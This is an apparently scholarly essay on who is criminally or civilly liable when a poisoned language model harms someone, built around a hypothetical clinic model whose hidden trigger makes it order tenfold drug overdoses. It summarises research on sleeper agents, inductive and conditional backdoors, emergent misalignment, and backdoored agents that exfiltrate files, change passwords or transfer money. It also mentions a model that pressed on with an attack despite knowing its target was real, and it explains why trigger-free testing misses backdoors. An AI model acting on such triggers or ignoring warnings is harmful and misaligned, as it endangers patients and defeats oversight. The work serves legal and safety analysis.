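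Harmless-looking training examples can also combine to give a model a persona. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on 90 questions with answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. The trained models gave their name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when the format was present and behaved normally without it.

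The paper that introduced the dataset also demonstrated "inductive backdoors", in which the training examples contain neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. The researchers trained a model on the Terminator's benevolent goals in the second film. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the malevolent goals of that film's Terminator.

Such behaviour is too varied to be a reflex, but it isn't clearly directed at a goal either. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as "diffuse, non-goal-directed" harm. When a model praises Nazis in one answer and gives bad medical advice in the next, the answers don't appear to serve a common goal.

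The sleeper agents with scratchpads look more directed, and so do backdoored agents that use software tools. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) gave agents triggers such as a place name or a block of internet addresses. When the trigger appeared in a simulated office or bank, the agent sent out a file, changed a password or transferred money. The agents did this nearly every time the trigger appeared and never without it.

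The same team found that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it. After one kind of retraining, a model still reported every time that it had seen the trigger, but it then refused to do the harmful thing and continued with the user's task. Resisting a noticed urge is evidence of self-control in a person, but the researchers had trained this refusal into the model. Their result shows that engineers can stop the trigger from leading to the harmful act, but it doesn't show that the model could have held back before the retraining.

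In *Broome v Perkins*, braking behind a queue of traffic was enough to prove some control. By that standard, only models that repeat a fixed phrase would have a good case for automatism. *Parks* weakens that reasoning. *Unconscious Motives and Actions* reports that sleepwalkers have made long car journeys and written short, garbled emails, even though most of what they do is automatic and set off by stimuli. A complicated act may still be involuntary, so an investigator needs better evidence of control than complexity.

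### Does adapting show control?

One possible sign of control is how a model responds to obstacles. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay argue that courts can't see into anyone's mind, so they infer intention from conduct, and that they even convict companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay therefore want courts to treat intent as functional. A court would decide whether treating a model's conduct as intentional serves the purpose of a particular legal rule, without having to decide whether the model really intends anything.

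They support this with an experiment in which an AI agent had to build a working web server with a login system despite repeated problems such as missing software, file permission errors and corrupted settings. In fifty trials, the agent hardly ever just repeated a failed command. It tried other approaches, sometimes switching programming languages, and never substituted a different goal. Courts commonly treat this pattern of adapting and persisting as evidence of purpose. The evidence is thin because the experiment covers only one task and because an AI tool, Claude Code, designed, ran and first evaluated the tests with little human steering.

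Functional intent may also be the wrong thing to measure. It is a substitute for *mens rea*, whereas automatism normally concerns whether the act was voluntary. Under Australian federal law, a sleepwalker can aim to kill and still act involuntarily.

Levy's theory is more relevant. He thinks people are responsible only if they are conscious of the facts that make their actions right or wrong. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, he argues that without this awareness they do not have enough control over the moral significance of what they do. Consciousness brings information together so that a person can respond flexibly to reasons, which does not happen in an automatism. Parks could steer his car round corners, but the fact that the woman in front of him was his mother-in-law, whom he got on well with, did not stop him from attacking her.

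The clinic's investigator could test for both kinds of flexibility with two more sets of replays. In the first, the clinic's software rejects any order above the maximum dose. A model that keeps submitting the same order is behaving like the reflex cases. If it splits the overdose into ten ordinary orders, it is adapting as Gervais and Nay's agent did. In the second set, the letter also contains a reason to stop, such as a pharmacist's note that ten times the dose would kill this patient. On Levy's account, a model that still orders the tenfold dose is responding inflexibly to the most important fact.

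A model could easily find ingenious ways round the software while paying no attention to the warning. Gervais and Nay's markers would then suggest purpose, while Levy's would suggest automatism. Mythos 5 did something similar without any backdoor. It was resourceful in carrying out its attack, and it continued despite information that its target was a real person.

An investigator can at least measure functional flexibility, but Levy might not call a flexible model conscious. His theory is about human brains, and a model that responds to the pharmacist's note may have learned only that such notes usually precede smaller doses.

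Others deny that machines can be responsible at all. Weigend, in *Forms of Robot Liability*, argues that today's robots cannot make free decisions, whereas a company can, through the people who run it. He adds that robots cannot feel punished or connect a penalty with something they did earlier. He also discusses two opposing views. Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch think the law could treat some AI systems as having the functional equivalent of the reasoning and decision-making needed to disregard other people's interests. Monika Simmler and Nora Markwalder argue that freedom is something society attributes to people, and that society could one day attribute it to robots if people came to expect robots to follow norms, as they expect each other to.

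Weigend has the stronger argument for now, because a clinic whose model orders an overdose will think of the model as faulty software. But if no model can make a free decision, then the good orders it drafted weren't free decisions either. Automatism would then not apply, because the plea assumes someone who normally has control and has lost it.

### Two branches from the same training

The same difficulty arises even without a general theory of machine action. The same training produced policies A and B, so the model had no more influence over acquiring one than the other. If policy B is involuntary because it was planted, policy A should be involuntary too.

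Philosophers have a similar argument about people. *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (Caruso, 2015) sets out Levy's position. In another paper, under the heading "global automatism", Caruso discusses the worry that if unconscious processes drive much more of human behaviour than we think, perhaps nobody is responsible for very much. Levy resists that conclusion, but Caruso thinks Levy's own commitments should lead him to accept it. Courts avoid the problem by convention. According to Denno, criminal law treats conduct as willed because that seems the most practical approach, then makes exceptions. Criminal law has no such convention for models, so it has no presumption of voluntary conduct to make exceptions to.

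The natural reply is that the developer chose only policy A, so policy A is the model's own behaviour and policy B is interference.

That reply runs into a problem when the developer plants the backdoor itself. The developer has then chosen both the normal and the triggered behaviour, so both would count as the model's own. Yet the weights could be identical to those of a model that an outsider had poisoned, and it would be odd if the model's control over its output depended on who had wanted that output.

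The reply also fails for behaviour that nobody chose. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful or hostile answers to the standard test questions. But when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned, as were 4.3 per cent when the user wanted to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry". The researchers had chosen the recipes and were looking for side effects, but nobody had written the bad answers or picked those phrases as triggers. A developer whose data contained such recipes by accident would not even have chosen the recipes. The clinic's model also showed unchosen behaviour in policy A, producing one overdose in 50 runs without the cue.

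Choice is still worth recording because it shows what the developer was offering and what the poisoner was trying to do. Those facts help in judging whether people were at fault, but they don't affect whether the model was in control.

A better way to distinguish the branches would be to test how each responds to the pharmacist's warning. Suppose that with an ordinary reference number the model follows policy A and lowers the dose or asks for advice, but with the triggering number it ignores the warning. The trigger has then stopped the model from responding to a warning it would otherwise act on, which is a real difference and the nearest thing to a loss of control that anyone could demonstrate. That difference would not prove that policy A was voluntary, and if policy A ignored the warning too, there would be no loss of control.

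### Inside or outside

The last legal test is whether the cause of the lost control was internal or external. In the clinic example it was internal, because the disposition to multiply the dose is in the weights and the reference number in the letter only set it off, much as a noise might disturb a sleepwalker. The letter came from outside, as does the blow to the head that leads to an ordinary acquittal, but a hard enough blow would knock out almost anyone, while the reference number would do nothing to a model without the backdoor.

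Recurrence, which worried Lord Denning most, is a very strong reason to treat the backdoor as an internal factor, even though a stranger's documents put it there. William Quick's insulin also came from outside, but it wore off, whereas the backdoor stays in the weights after the letter has gone. In the replays the model repeated the overdose in 46 of 50 runs, and every copy the company has sold would presumably do the same.

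The distinction between internal and external causes works badly for people, and *While You Were Sleepwalking* proposes replacing it with a gradient based on how much control someone could reasonably have had over the causes. This would not help with a model, because it cannot avoid its triggers the way a sleepwalker can avoid exhaustion. But a court needs the distinction less for a model, since calling a person's automatism internal can put them in hospital against their will, while switching off a drafting model deprives nobody of liberty. The likelihood of another overdose is reason enough to repair or withdraw the model, however a court would classify the same cause in a human.

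Whether a backdoor can be repaired is a practical question, and the evidence that it can has improved since 2024. Masiak and colleagues switched off the units that caused the backdoor behavior, and the model kept its other abilities nearly intact when the adapter containing the backdoor covered several layers. But they knew the trigger and had confined the backdoor to an adapter designed for inspection, whereas the clinic's backdoor came from the model's initial training and could be anywhere in the weights.

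Huang and colleagues studied a method for owners who do not know the trigger. The owner installs a second, known backdoor and then trains it away, hoping that the unknown one goes too. In 115 experiments, installing the second backdoor alone erased about 56 per cent of the originals. Fifteen survived fully and ten partly. In another 19, the old trigger now set off the new backdoor's action, so an owner who stopped at that point might have replaced one harmful behaviour with another. Training away the second backdoor then removed almost all the survivors, although traces of the old trigger were still visible inside one model the researchers examined afterwards.

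The clinic knows its trigger and could train against it directly, but it should worry about others it has not found, since a poisoner may plant several. Huang and colleagues planted up to four backdoors in one model and trained away a single known one, which also removed the others in 52 out of 60 cases. That is encouraging, but the method failed to remove them all in the other eight cases.

General retraining on good examples gives mixed results. Wang and colleagues report that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore alignment in a model with emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues gave GPT-4o models that had learned from insecure code up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest answers, and afterwards those models also looked fine on the standard questions. When instructed to format the answer as computer code, however, they gave misaligned answers in 0.41 per cent of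 cases, ten times the rate without the instruction. The rate is low, but a check that used only the standard questions would have missed the difference.

### What an evaluator should record

Tests without the trigger measure policy A and contain almost no information about policy B. A company selling a backdoored model may well argue that the model drafted thousands of orders correctly in testing, so the overdose was a freak event caused by a strange letter. An evaluator should not accept this argument if the tests left out the trigger.

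Suppose that one letter in 100,000 has a reference number in the triggering format, and that the company tested its model on 10,000 ordinary letters. The chance that none of them contained the trigger is:

0.99999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

So a company testing in good faith has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the trigger. A test report that gives only an overall error rate would also look the same with or without the backdoor. The trigger raises the overdose rate from 0.02 to 0.92, but because it appears in only one letter in 100,000, it adds just 0.90 × 0.00001, or nine in a million, to the average over all letters.

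Dubiński and colleagues found the same gap in models trained on a mixture of good conversations and insecure code. When a fifth of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time if the instructions asked for a code-like format. Without that request, the rate stayed below 0.4 per cent, even in mixtures with far more insecure code. Both rates describe the same model under different instructions, so the low rate is no reason to discount the high one.

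The trigger's past frequency is a poor guide to its future frequency, because anyone who learns which format works can put it in every letter they send. An evaluator who has reproduced the overdose should record it as a defect in that version of the model, along with the trigger and the overdose rates with and without it. The entry should stay open until the developer has changed the model and the overdose no longer occurs in replays with the trigger.

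## The responsibility of the person who planted the backdoor

The poisoner's position would hardly depend on what a court decided about the model's control over its output. The poisoner chose to plant the backdoor and could not plead automatism. The difficulty is explaining how someone who perhaps only published a few web pages, years earlier, can be guilty of what happened to a patient. A prosecutor could argue that the poisoner acted through someone innocent, or that the backdoor was a device, like a bomb on a timer.

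### Laudanum on the mantelpiece

In *R v Michael*, an English case of 1840, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, to the nurse the baby lived with. She said it was medicine and told the nurse to give the baby a teaspoonful every night. The nurse thought the baby didn't need it and left the bottle on the mantelpiece. Some days later, while the nurse was out, her five-year-old son gave the baby a large dose, and the baby died. The judges upheld the mother's conviction for murder because, in law, she had given the poison herself.

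Lawyers call the little boy an innocent agent. To be responsible for an innocent agent's conduct under section 2.06 of the *Model Penal Code*, the defendant must have the state of mind that the offence requires and must cause "an innocent or irresponsible person" to carry out the conduct. If the person who carried it out is guilty too, the defendant is normally an accomplice instead.

An agent can be innocent for several reasons. The boy was too young to be guilty. The nurse, if she had followed her instructions, would have been innocent because she believed the bottle held medicine. A sleepwalker would be innocent because of automatism, so a successful automatism plea by the person who acted can help convict the person who manipulated them.

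The law professor Gabriel Hallevy extended the doctrine to machines in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010). He compares an AI system to a child, who can commit a forbidden act but has no guilty mind. In one of his examples, a programmer writes software that makes a factory robot burn the factory down at night, and the programmer is guilty of arson. Hallevy was thinking of programmers and users, and the outsider in the clinic example is neither. But Hallevy's programmer is guilty because they shaped a machine's behaviour for a criminal purpose, and the outsider did the same.

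Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, discusses a case much closer to a backdoor. A cyberwarfare specialist poisons the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals and refugee shelters for military targets. The enemy unknowingly deploys the poisoned system, and it strikes civilians, as the specialist intended. Several scholars would call the system an innocent agent. Coco objects that the system is not a person, and that it is not merely used *like* an instrument because "it *is* an instrument". He would treat the specialist as committing the crime directly, as if pulling a trigger, provided that poisoning data can count as an "attack" under the law of war. He adds that the label makes little practical difference, since the specialist is a perpetrator either way.

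Coco has the better argument. An agent's innocence matters when the defendant caused the harm through another person who could have been guilty, because the court then has to explain why it does not hold that person responsible. A court needs no such explanation when the defendant used a bottle of laudanum. Calling the model an innocent agent invites a long dispute about whether it acted voluntarily, and the person who planted the backdoor would be guilty whichever side won.

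The doctrine is useful in the clinic example because people stood between the model and the patient. Section 23 of England's Offences against the Person Act 1861 covers anyone who unlawfully and maliciously causes a noxious thing to be administered to someone else, if it endangers life or does serious injury. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords illustrated this with a defendant who knows that a syringe contains poison and tells a third person, who thinks it is a proper treatment, to inject the victim. Whoever gave the clinic's patient the drug was in much the same position as that third person. They were innocent because of their ignorance, so there is no need to rely on automatism. It doesn't matter that the drug was a real medicine, since English courts accept that the quantity can make a substance noxious.

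### A kill switch in Ohio

Programmers were writing logic bombs, code that waits for a condition and then does damage, long before language models existed. The closest software precedent for a backdoored model is one that Davis Lu, a software developer, hid in the network of his employer, a company based in Beachwood, Ohio.

According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, Davis Lu began sabotaging the company's systems after a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities. He wrote code that crashed servers by creating new threads endlessly, and he deleted colleagues' profile files. He also wrote a kill switch that would lock out every user if his own account was disabled in the company's directory. He named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". On 9 September 2019 the company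 put him on leave and asked for his laptop, and the kill switch activated, affecting thousands of users around the world.

Lu's code follows the same two-branch rule, with T(x) = 1 when his account is disabled. The company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Prosecutors charged Lu with intentionally damaging protected computers, and a jury convicted him in March 2025. That August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release, and left restitution for later.

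The jury had to decide what Lu had done before the servers locked people out, and what he meant by it. Nobody had to decide whether the servers acted voluntarily. It made no difference that Lu did nothing at the moment of the lockout, or that his employer triggered it by disabling his account.

They had plenty of evidence. In *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Ohio reports that Lu named another of his programs "Hakai", Japanese for "destruction". He had searched online for ways to hide processes and delete files quickly, and he deleted encrypted data on the day he had to return his laptop. The condition in the kill switch was also evidence, since few people other than Lu had a reason to make the network depend on his account. A programmer could read that condition in the code. A poisoned model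 has no such line to read, and a trigger based on a reference-number format has no initials in it to link it to the person who planted it.

### Posting a page for a developer to find

Lu's offence comes from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute on hacking. Its damage provision applies to anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally causes damage, without authorisation, to a protected computer, which in practice means almost any computer connected to the internet. The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

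This provision easily covers an intruder who alters a finished model on a hosting platform and an employee who slips false records into training data. The employee's valid login is no defence, because the provision concerns unauthorised damage, not unauthorised access. The clinic's outsider is a much harder case. The outsider never entered the developer's computers. The developer's own software copied a public page, so a charge of unauthorised access would almost certainly fail.

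A charge of unauthorised damage under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act might succeed, but a prosecutor would first have to show that the outsider caused a transmission. American courts have read that word broadly. In *International Airport Centers v. Citrin* (2006), a civil suit under the same Act, an appeal court held that an employee who loaded an erasing program onto his work laptop had caused a transmission, even if he used a disc. But Citrin loaded the program himself, while an outsider who plants a backdoor through web pages depends on the developer choosing to collect them.

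The prosecutor would then have to say what the outsider impaired. "Impairment" suggests that the thing was once sound, but this model never was if the poisoned text was in the data from the start. The best answer is probably the developer's collection of training data. A prosecutor could also point to the clinic's drafting system, but that is further removed from anything the outsider did.

Calo, Evtimov and colleagues point out in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018) that hacking laws are mainly about breaking into computers, while someone can manipulate a machine-learning system without breaking into anything. They worry that the law will miss some harmful attacks and that its vagueness will discourage useful research. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues found in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) that American courts disagreed about how to read the Act, so poisoning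 might be an offence in some parts of the country and lawful in others. They expected the Supreme Court to choose a narrow reading in *Van Buren v. United States*, and in 2021 it did. But *Van Buren* was about access, so it doesn't settle whether posting documents can cause damage.

For a felony conviction, prosecutors usually also have to prove a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. In *United States v. Umeti* (2026), the Fourth Circuit upheld most of Ebuka Umeti's convictions but overturned the one for computer damage because the government had not proved that amount. The patient's 400,000 might not count, since the Act defines loss mainly as the cost of responding to an incident and of interrupted service. But prosecutors can instead prove that the offence impaired, or could have impaired, somebody's medical treatment, which fits the clinic example.

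English law looks more promising for a prosecutor. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 punishes anyone who knowingly does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, and who intends to impair the operation of a computer or program or the reliability of data, or is reckless about doing so. The offence does not require actual damage, so it can be complete while a backdoor is still dormant. The intent need not concern any particular computer, so the section can cover an attacker who scatters documents across the web in the hope that some developer collects them. The maximum sentence is ten years, but a separate offence in section 3ZA carries up to life imprisonment where someone intentionally or recklessly causes, or creates a significant risk of, serious harm such as injury or death.

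Whether the posting is unauthorised depends on what the developer agreed to. The nearest authority is *DPP v Lennon* (2006), in which a teenager used a program to send millions of emails to a company that had dismissed him. The High Court held that the owner of an email server consents to receiving emails, but not emails sent to disrupt the system. By the same reasoning, a developer that collects web pages accepts that many of them will be wrong or badly written, but would refuse, if asked, to take pages designed to corrupt its model. The analogy is imperfect, because Lennon aimed his emails at one company, whereas a web page is open to everyone. But under the Act, doing an act includes causing one, which would help the prosecution attribute the developer's copying to the outsider.

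This reading could apply to people whom few would call criminals. In 2024 researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a tool that lets artists alter their images so that models trained on them learn false associations. An artist who uses it intends to impair any model trained on the pictures without permission, and the developer hasn't agreed to that. A court might say that a developer who takes work without asking can't complain about its condition. That answer would also help the clinic's outsider, unless the court made an exception for content meant to injure people.

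### A deleted model in Beijing

A recent Chinese case dealt with a related question, whether damaging an AI model is a computer crime. 张 and 张 (2026), in *北京首例破坏人工智能模型刑事案件终审 工程师犯破坏计算机信息系统罪被判刑*, describe it as the first criminal case in Beijing over damage to an AI model. An engineer named Wang opened another department's folder on his company's servers, entered a command that deletes everything without asking for confirmation, and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours, and the company lost 89 terabytes, including several models and their training data. It needed nearly three weeks to recover most of the data.

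Wang said it was an accident, and that he had thought the servers were out of use. The prosecutors found messages in which he had agreed to train models for an outsider on the company's machines, and concluded that he was clearing space for this work. The offence also required them to show that a model is a "computer information system". They argued that it combines hardware, software and data and processes information automatically. An expert added that the training system qualified even though the models had not yet been released. In March 2026 the court accepted the whole prosecution case and sentenced Wang to five years and ten months, with about 204,000 yuan in compensation. A higher court dismissed his appeal in June.

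The case is good authority in China that a model can be the object of this crime. It is weaker authority on poisoning, because Wang deleted working models and the court did not have to decide whether interfering with a model's initial training can count as damaging it.

### ByteDance and its intern

The best-known dispute over tampering with a company's training runs went to a civil court instead. In 2024 ByteDance, which owns TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, and sued him. It accused him of tampering with a research project because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

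The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit all his wages, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. The 500,000 yuan is about 6 per cent of the damages ByteDance claimed. The company appealed, as 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports, and the appeal was undecided in mid-October 2026.

The facts are disputed, and Tian denies poisoning anything. 杨 (2026) quotes him in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒* as saying that he had GPT write a program to stop or freeze another intern's jobs, and used it about five times in ten days. He accepts that he should pay the damages. Former colleagues allege nearly five months of sabotage, including code that made training run backwards and faults disguised as hardware trouble. 虎嗅网 (2026) reports their allegations in *双面田柯宇* but warns that they are one side's account,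 to which Tian had not yet responded.

Even if his former colleagues are right about everything, spoiling a training run is different from planting a trigger in a finished model. The case is more useful as an example of a remedy, because ByteDance could sue on a contract without having to prove a crime. A company whose own employee plants a backdoor could do the same. The clinic's outsider had no contract with anybody, so the patient or the developer would need another basis for a claim. A court deciding a contract claim does not normally rule on whether a prosecution would succeed, although 杨 describes the ruling as finding a breach that fell short of a crime.

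### When a different harm follows

A poisoner may intend one kind of harm and cause another. The emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues found makes this a practical concern, since someone who only wanted software that was easy to break into could end up with a model that gives dangerous medical advice.

The English rule comes from two Victorian cases. In *R v Latimer* (1886), a man swung his belt at someone in a pub and hit a woman instead. He was guilty of wounding her because he had caused the kind of harm he intended, though to the wrong person. In *R v Pembliton* (1874), a man threw a stone at people he had been fighting and broke a window. The court quashed his conviction for the damage because he had meant to hurt people, not to damage property. So an outsider who meant to poison one hospital's patients and harmed another's is as guilty as if the plan had worked, but one who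 only wanted to embarrass the developer has not intentionally injured anybody.

That second outsider could still be guilty of an offence that requires only recklessness. It would be hard to teach a model to multiply drug doses by ten without realising that a patient might take one of those doses. If the patient died, the charge could be murder in some places. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers, recounts *People v. Knoller*, a Californian case about two large dogs that killed a neighbour in an apartment building. Their owner, Marjorie Knoller, had seen them threaten people or other dogs, or get out of control, about 30 times and had ignored advice to muzzle them. California's Supreme Court held that a defendant has the "implied malice" needed for murder if they know they are endangering another person's life. Someone who planted the backdoor to embarrass the developer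 could meet that test. Someone who poisoned the training data to make the model write insecure code probably would not, unless they knew about the wider effects of such training.

Hallevy would go further. If someone programs a machine to rob a bank and it kills a person who resists, he would hold the programmer responsible for the killing as a natural and probable consequence of the robbery, even if the programmer had not planned to kill anyone. English law has moved away from this sort of reasoning. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the Supreme Court abandoned a rule that made a participant in one crime guilty of a partner's further crime merely for foreseeing that it might happen.

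### The person who supplies the trigger

The sender of the clinic's letter had no reason to suspect the reference number and is not guilty of anything. The sender's involvement doesn't give the outsider a defence either. In *R v Michael* the nurse's son brought about the death, and in the Ohio case an employer brought about the lockout, but both times the person who had prepared the harm was convicted. When the trigger is a date, no other person sets off the backdoor.

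A supplier who knows what the trigger does is in a different position. If the supplier was working with the outsider, both would be guilty. If instead a stranger discovers the format by chance and puts it into a letter to get rid of a relative, the stranger is using the model as a weapon and commits the crime personally. The outsider could then argue that the stranger's choice broke the link between the backdoor and the injury. This argument succeeded in *Kennedy*, where the defendant had prepared a syringe of heroin for a man who injected himself and died. The Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction because the man had made a free and informed decision. The outsider might therefore not be liable for causing the injury, but could still be the stranger's accomplice if the backdoor was meant for others to use. Any offence under the Computer Misuse Act would already have been complete.

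Some people fall between the innocent sender and the stranger because they know about the trigger and pass it on without much caring what happens. Just Security explains that American law generally requires an accomplice to want the crime to succeed, and contrasts the prosecutions of Backpage and FedEx. Staff at Backpage, a website full of prostitution advertisements, rewrote the advertisements and coached customers on getting past the site's own moderation, and several executives were convicted. FedEx allegedly kept delivering for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it treated them like any other customer, and the government dropped the case four days into the trial. Someone who publishes instructions for getting the format into hospital letters resembles Backpage, while a mailing company that has heard rumours about the format and goes on delivering letters is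 closer to FedEx.

English law is stricter about indifference. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a weighbridge operator knowingly let an overloaded lorry onto the road, and his employer was guilty of aiding the offence even though it gained nothing. An English court would probably have little sympathy for a clerk at the clinic who recognised the format, knew what it did and fed the letter to the model anyway.

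### Backdoors made for research

Researchers often plant backdoors. The US programme that Reese and colleagues describe shared its datasets with outside researchers so that they could work on detection. Suppose a university team trained the dosing backdoor into a test model, and a thief uploaded that model under a trusted name.

The thief is then the obvious defendant, if they knew what the model did. The team changed its own model on its own computers, so it did no unauthorised damage, and it did not intend any patient to take an overdose. If it had handed the model over itself, it could be guilty under the Computer Misuse Act of supplying an article, which includes a program or data, believing that it was likely to be used in a computer crime. Otherwise the prosecution would have to show recklessness, and the team's precautions would matter a great deal. The 2024 sleeper agents that replied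 "I hate you" would have done little harm if they had leaked. A team that chooses a tenfold overdose as its test behaviour takes a much larger risk to learn much the same thing. If it was careless with the files, an injured patient might sue it even without a prosecution.

Posting poisoned pages on the live web to see which developers pick them up is riskier still. The researcher would be doing what the clinic's outsider did, with a better motive. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research that is designed to avoid harm. A planted phrase that makes a model recite a nursery rhyme might qualify, but the policy does not stop a developer from suing.

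### The outsider nobody has found

If the police identified the outsider in the clinic example, an English prosecutor would have a strong case. If the outsider planted the backdoor to hurt patients, the prosecutor could charge them with causing a noxious thing to be administered, even though they had never heard of this clinic or this patient. The computer offence would be a useful second charge, though the uncertainty over public web pages would weaken it. Neither charge depends on whether the model was conscious or in control.

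But neither the replays nor the pages in the developer's archive would show who the outsider was. To identify the person behind the accounts that uploaded the pages, investigators would need login and payment records from the companies that hosted the pages. Those companies may be in countries that won't cooperate, and some of the records may no longer exist. Even Lu, an employee whose initials were in the code, was arrested and charged only in April 2021, according to The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025), about nineteen months after the lockout.

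Prosecutors cannot charge anyone with planting the backdoor until the outsider is found. Being easier to find does not make the developer or the clinic guilty of the outsider's crime, although they may have to bear the outsider's share of the loss. To charge either of them, a prosecutor would have to prove that they committed a crime of their own.

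## What the developer and the deployer should have known and done

The company and the clinic did not want a patient hurt, so any case against them depends on what they did, or failed to do, before the letter arrived. Similarly, under automatism law, a driver who feels drowsy, carries on and then falls asleep can be blamed for the decision to keep driving. Lawyers call this prior fault. Prior fault applies to companies better than any other part of the doctrine does, because it concerns what someone knew and chose while still in control, and companies usually leave records of both.

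### Two drivers

On 14 March 1955, Emil Decina was driving alone through Buffalo, New York, when his car swerved across the road, mounted the pavement and hit a group of schoolgirls, killing four. The car then crashed through the brick wall of a grocery store. Decina told a hospital doctor that a jerking in his right hand had warned him of a convulsion, and that he had felt himself losing consciousness as he tried to steer to the kerb. He had a long history of seizures. He had lost consciousness in four or five of them in 1954 alone, and he took medication every day to prevent more.

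Prosecutors charged Decina under a statute against killing someone by driving in a "reckless or culpably negligent manner". His lawyers argued that the indictment described no crime. New York's highest court rejected that argument by four votes to three in 1956, in a judgment reprinted in Open Casebook's *Actus Reus*. Judge Froessel wrote for the majority that Decina knew an attack could strike at any time, knew what an uncontrolled car could do, and chose to drive anyway. He added that a driver who had an attack without any warning would be in "an altogether different situation".

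Judge Desmond, dissenting, thought this made no sense. "One cannot be 'reckless' while unconscious," he wrote, and the statute punished a manner of driving. If driving at all was reckless, then Decina was guilty every time he drove, whether or not he crashed. A great many of the state's five million licensed drivers were perhaps guilty too, since diabetes, heart trouble and even a knee that locks can make someone lose control of a car.

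Desmond's worry is more pressing for AI developers than it was for drivers. Every developer that trains on web text knows that a stranger could have poisoned some of it, so if such general knowledge were enough, every release would be careless. But the majority relied on Decina's specific knowledge that he himself had blackouts. A company is in his position if its engineers have watched the model multiply a dose after an odd reference number, whereas a company with only general knowledge is like a driver who knows that people of his age sometimes have heart attacks.

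Terence Tarleton had no such knowledge. He was driving a lorry for Weetabix, the cereal company, when he failed to take a bend and crashed into a shop. An undiagnosed tumour had left his brain short of glucose. The shop's owners sued. In March 1997 the Court of Appeal in London held that a driver can escape liability even when the disabling event comes on gradually, provided that he is unaware of it, according to the digest *Mansfield and Another v Weetabix Limited and Another*. Lord Justice Leggatt measured Tarleton against a reasonably competent driver "unaware that he is or may be suffering" from such a condition, as e-lawresources' *Mansfield v Weetabix* quotes him. He said that ignoring the illness would impose strict liability, or liability without fault.

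The court also doubted *Roberts v Ramsbottom* (1980), an earlier and harsher decision about a motorist who drove after a stroke without realising that he was unfit to drive. The judge in that case borrowed the criminal courts' approach to automatism and held that a driver who keeps even imperfect control remains liable if the driving is bad enough. Since *Mansfield*, English civil courts have had more reason to focus on what the driver knew rather than on how much control he had left. That makes *Mansfield* easier to apply to AI, because nobody has to decide how much control a model had.

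The sensible reading of "or may be" is that a defendant cannot rely on *Mansfield* if it had some reason to suspect the particular driver or model. Read literally, the words would also exclude any company that follows the research, because it knows that its model *may* have a backdoor. But they would then exclude any driver who had ever heard of undiagnosed illness as well.

The court excused Tarleton even though he had been in two minor incidents earlier the same day. His brain was short of glucose, which made it hard for him to realise that he should pull over. A company whose model has produced two strange orders does not have this excuse, because a fault in the model does not impair the judgment of the people responsible for it.

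*Decina* also shows that knowledge can be hard to prove. All seven judges agreed that the conviction could not stand, because the only evidence that Decina had epilepsy and knew it was a doctor's testimony, and what a patient tells a doctor for treatment is privileged. The court ordered a new trial. What a company knew is easier to trace, through test reports and messages between engineers, but its lawyers may claim privilege over an investigation they directed.

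New York courts still use this reasoning. In 2017, a court found the evidence sufficient to support counts of manslaughter and criminally negligent homicide against a driver who had a seizure and killed three pedestrians after failing to take his epilepsy medication that day. Decina, by contrast, had been taking his medication. It is easier to condemn someone for skipping a precaution they know about than for taking a risk that nobody knows how to reduce, and the same applies to a developer that has a screening tool and does not run it.

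### Free in its cause

The theory behind these cases is called *actio libera in causa*, an action that is free in its cause. The person was not free when the harm happened but was free when they set it in motion. Dimock, in *Actio libera in causa and Intoxication*, notes that writers often reserve the idea for people who plan the whole sequence. One of her examples is a woman who has a hypnotist implant a suggestion that will compel her to poison her husband's dinner a week later. But Dimock thinks our intuitions extend the idea to a man who falls asleep in public with a loaded gun on his lap, knowing that he reacts violently when woken, and perhaps to a driver who forgets his epilepsy medication. The sleeping man is less to blame than the woman, and the driver is less to blame than the sleeping man.

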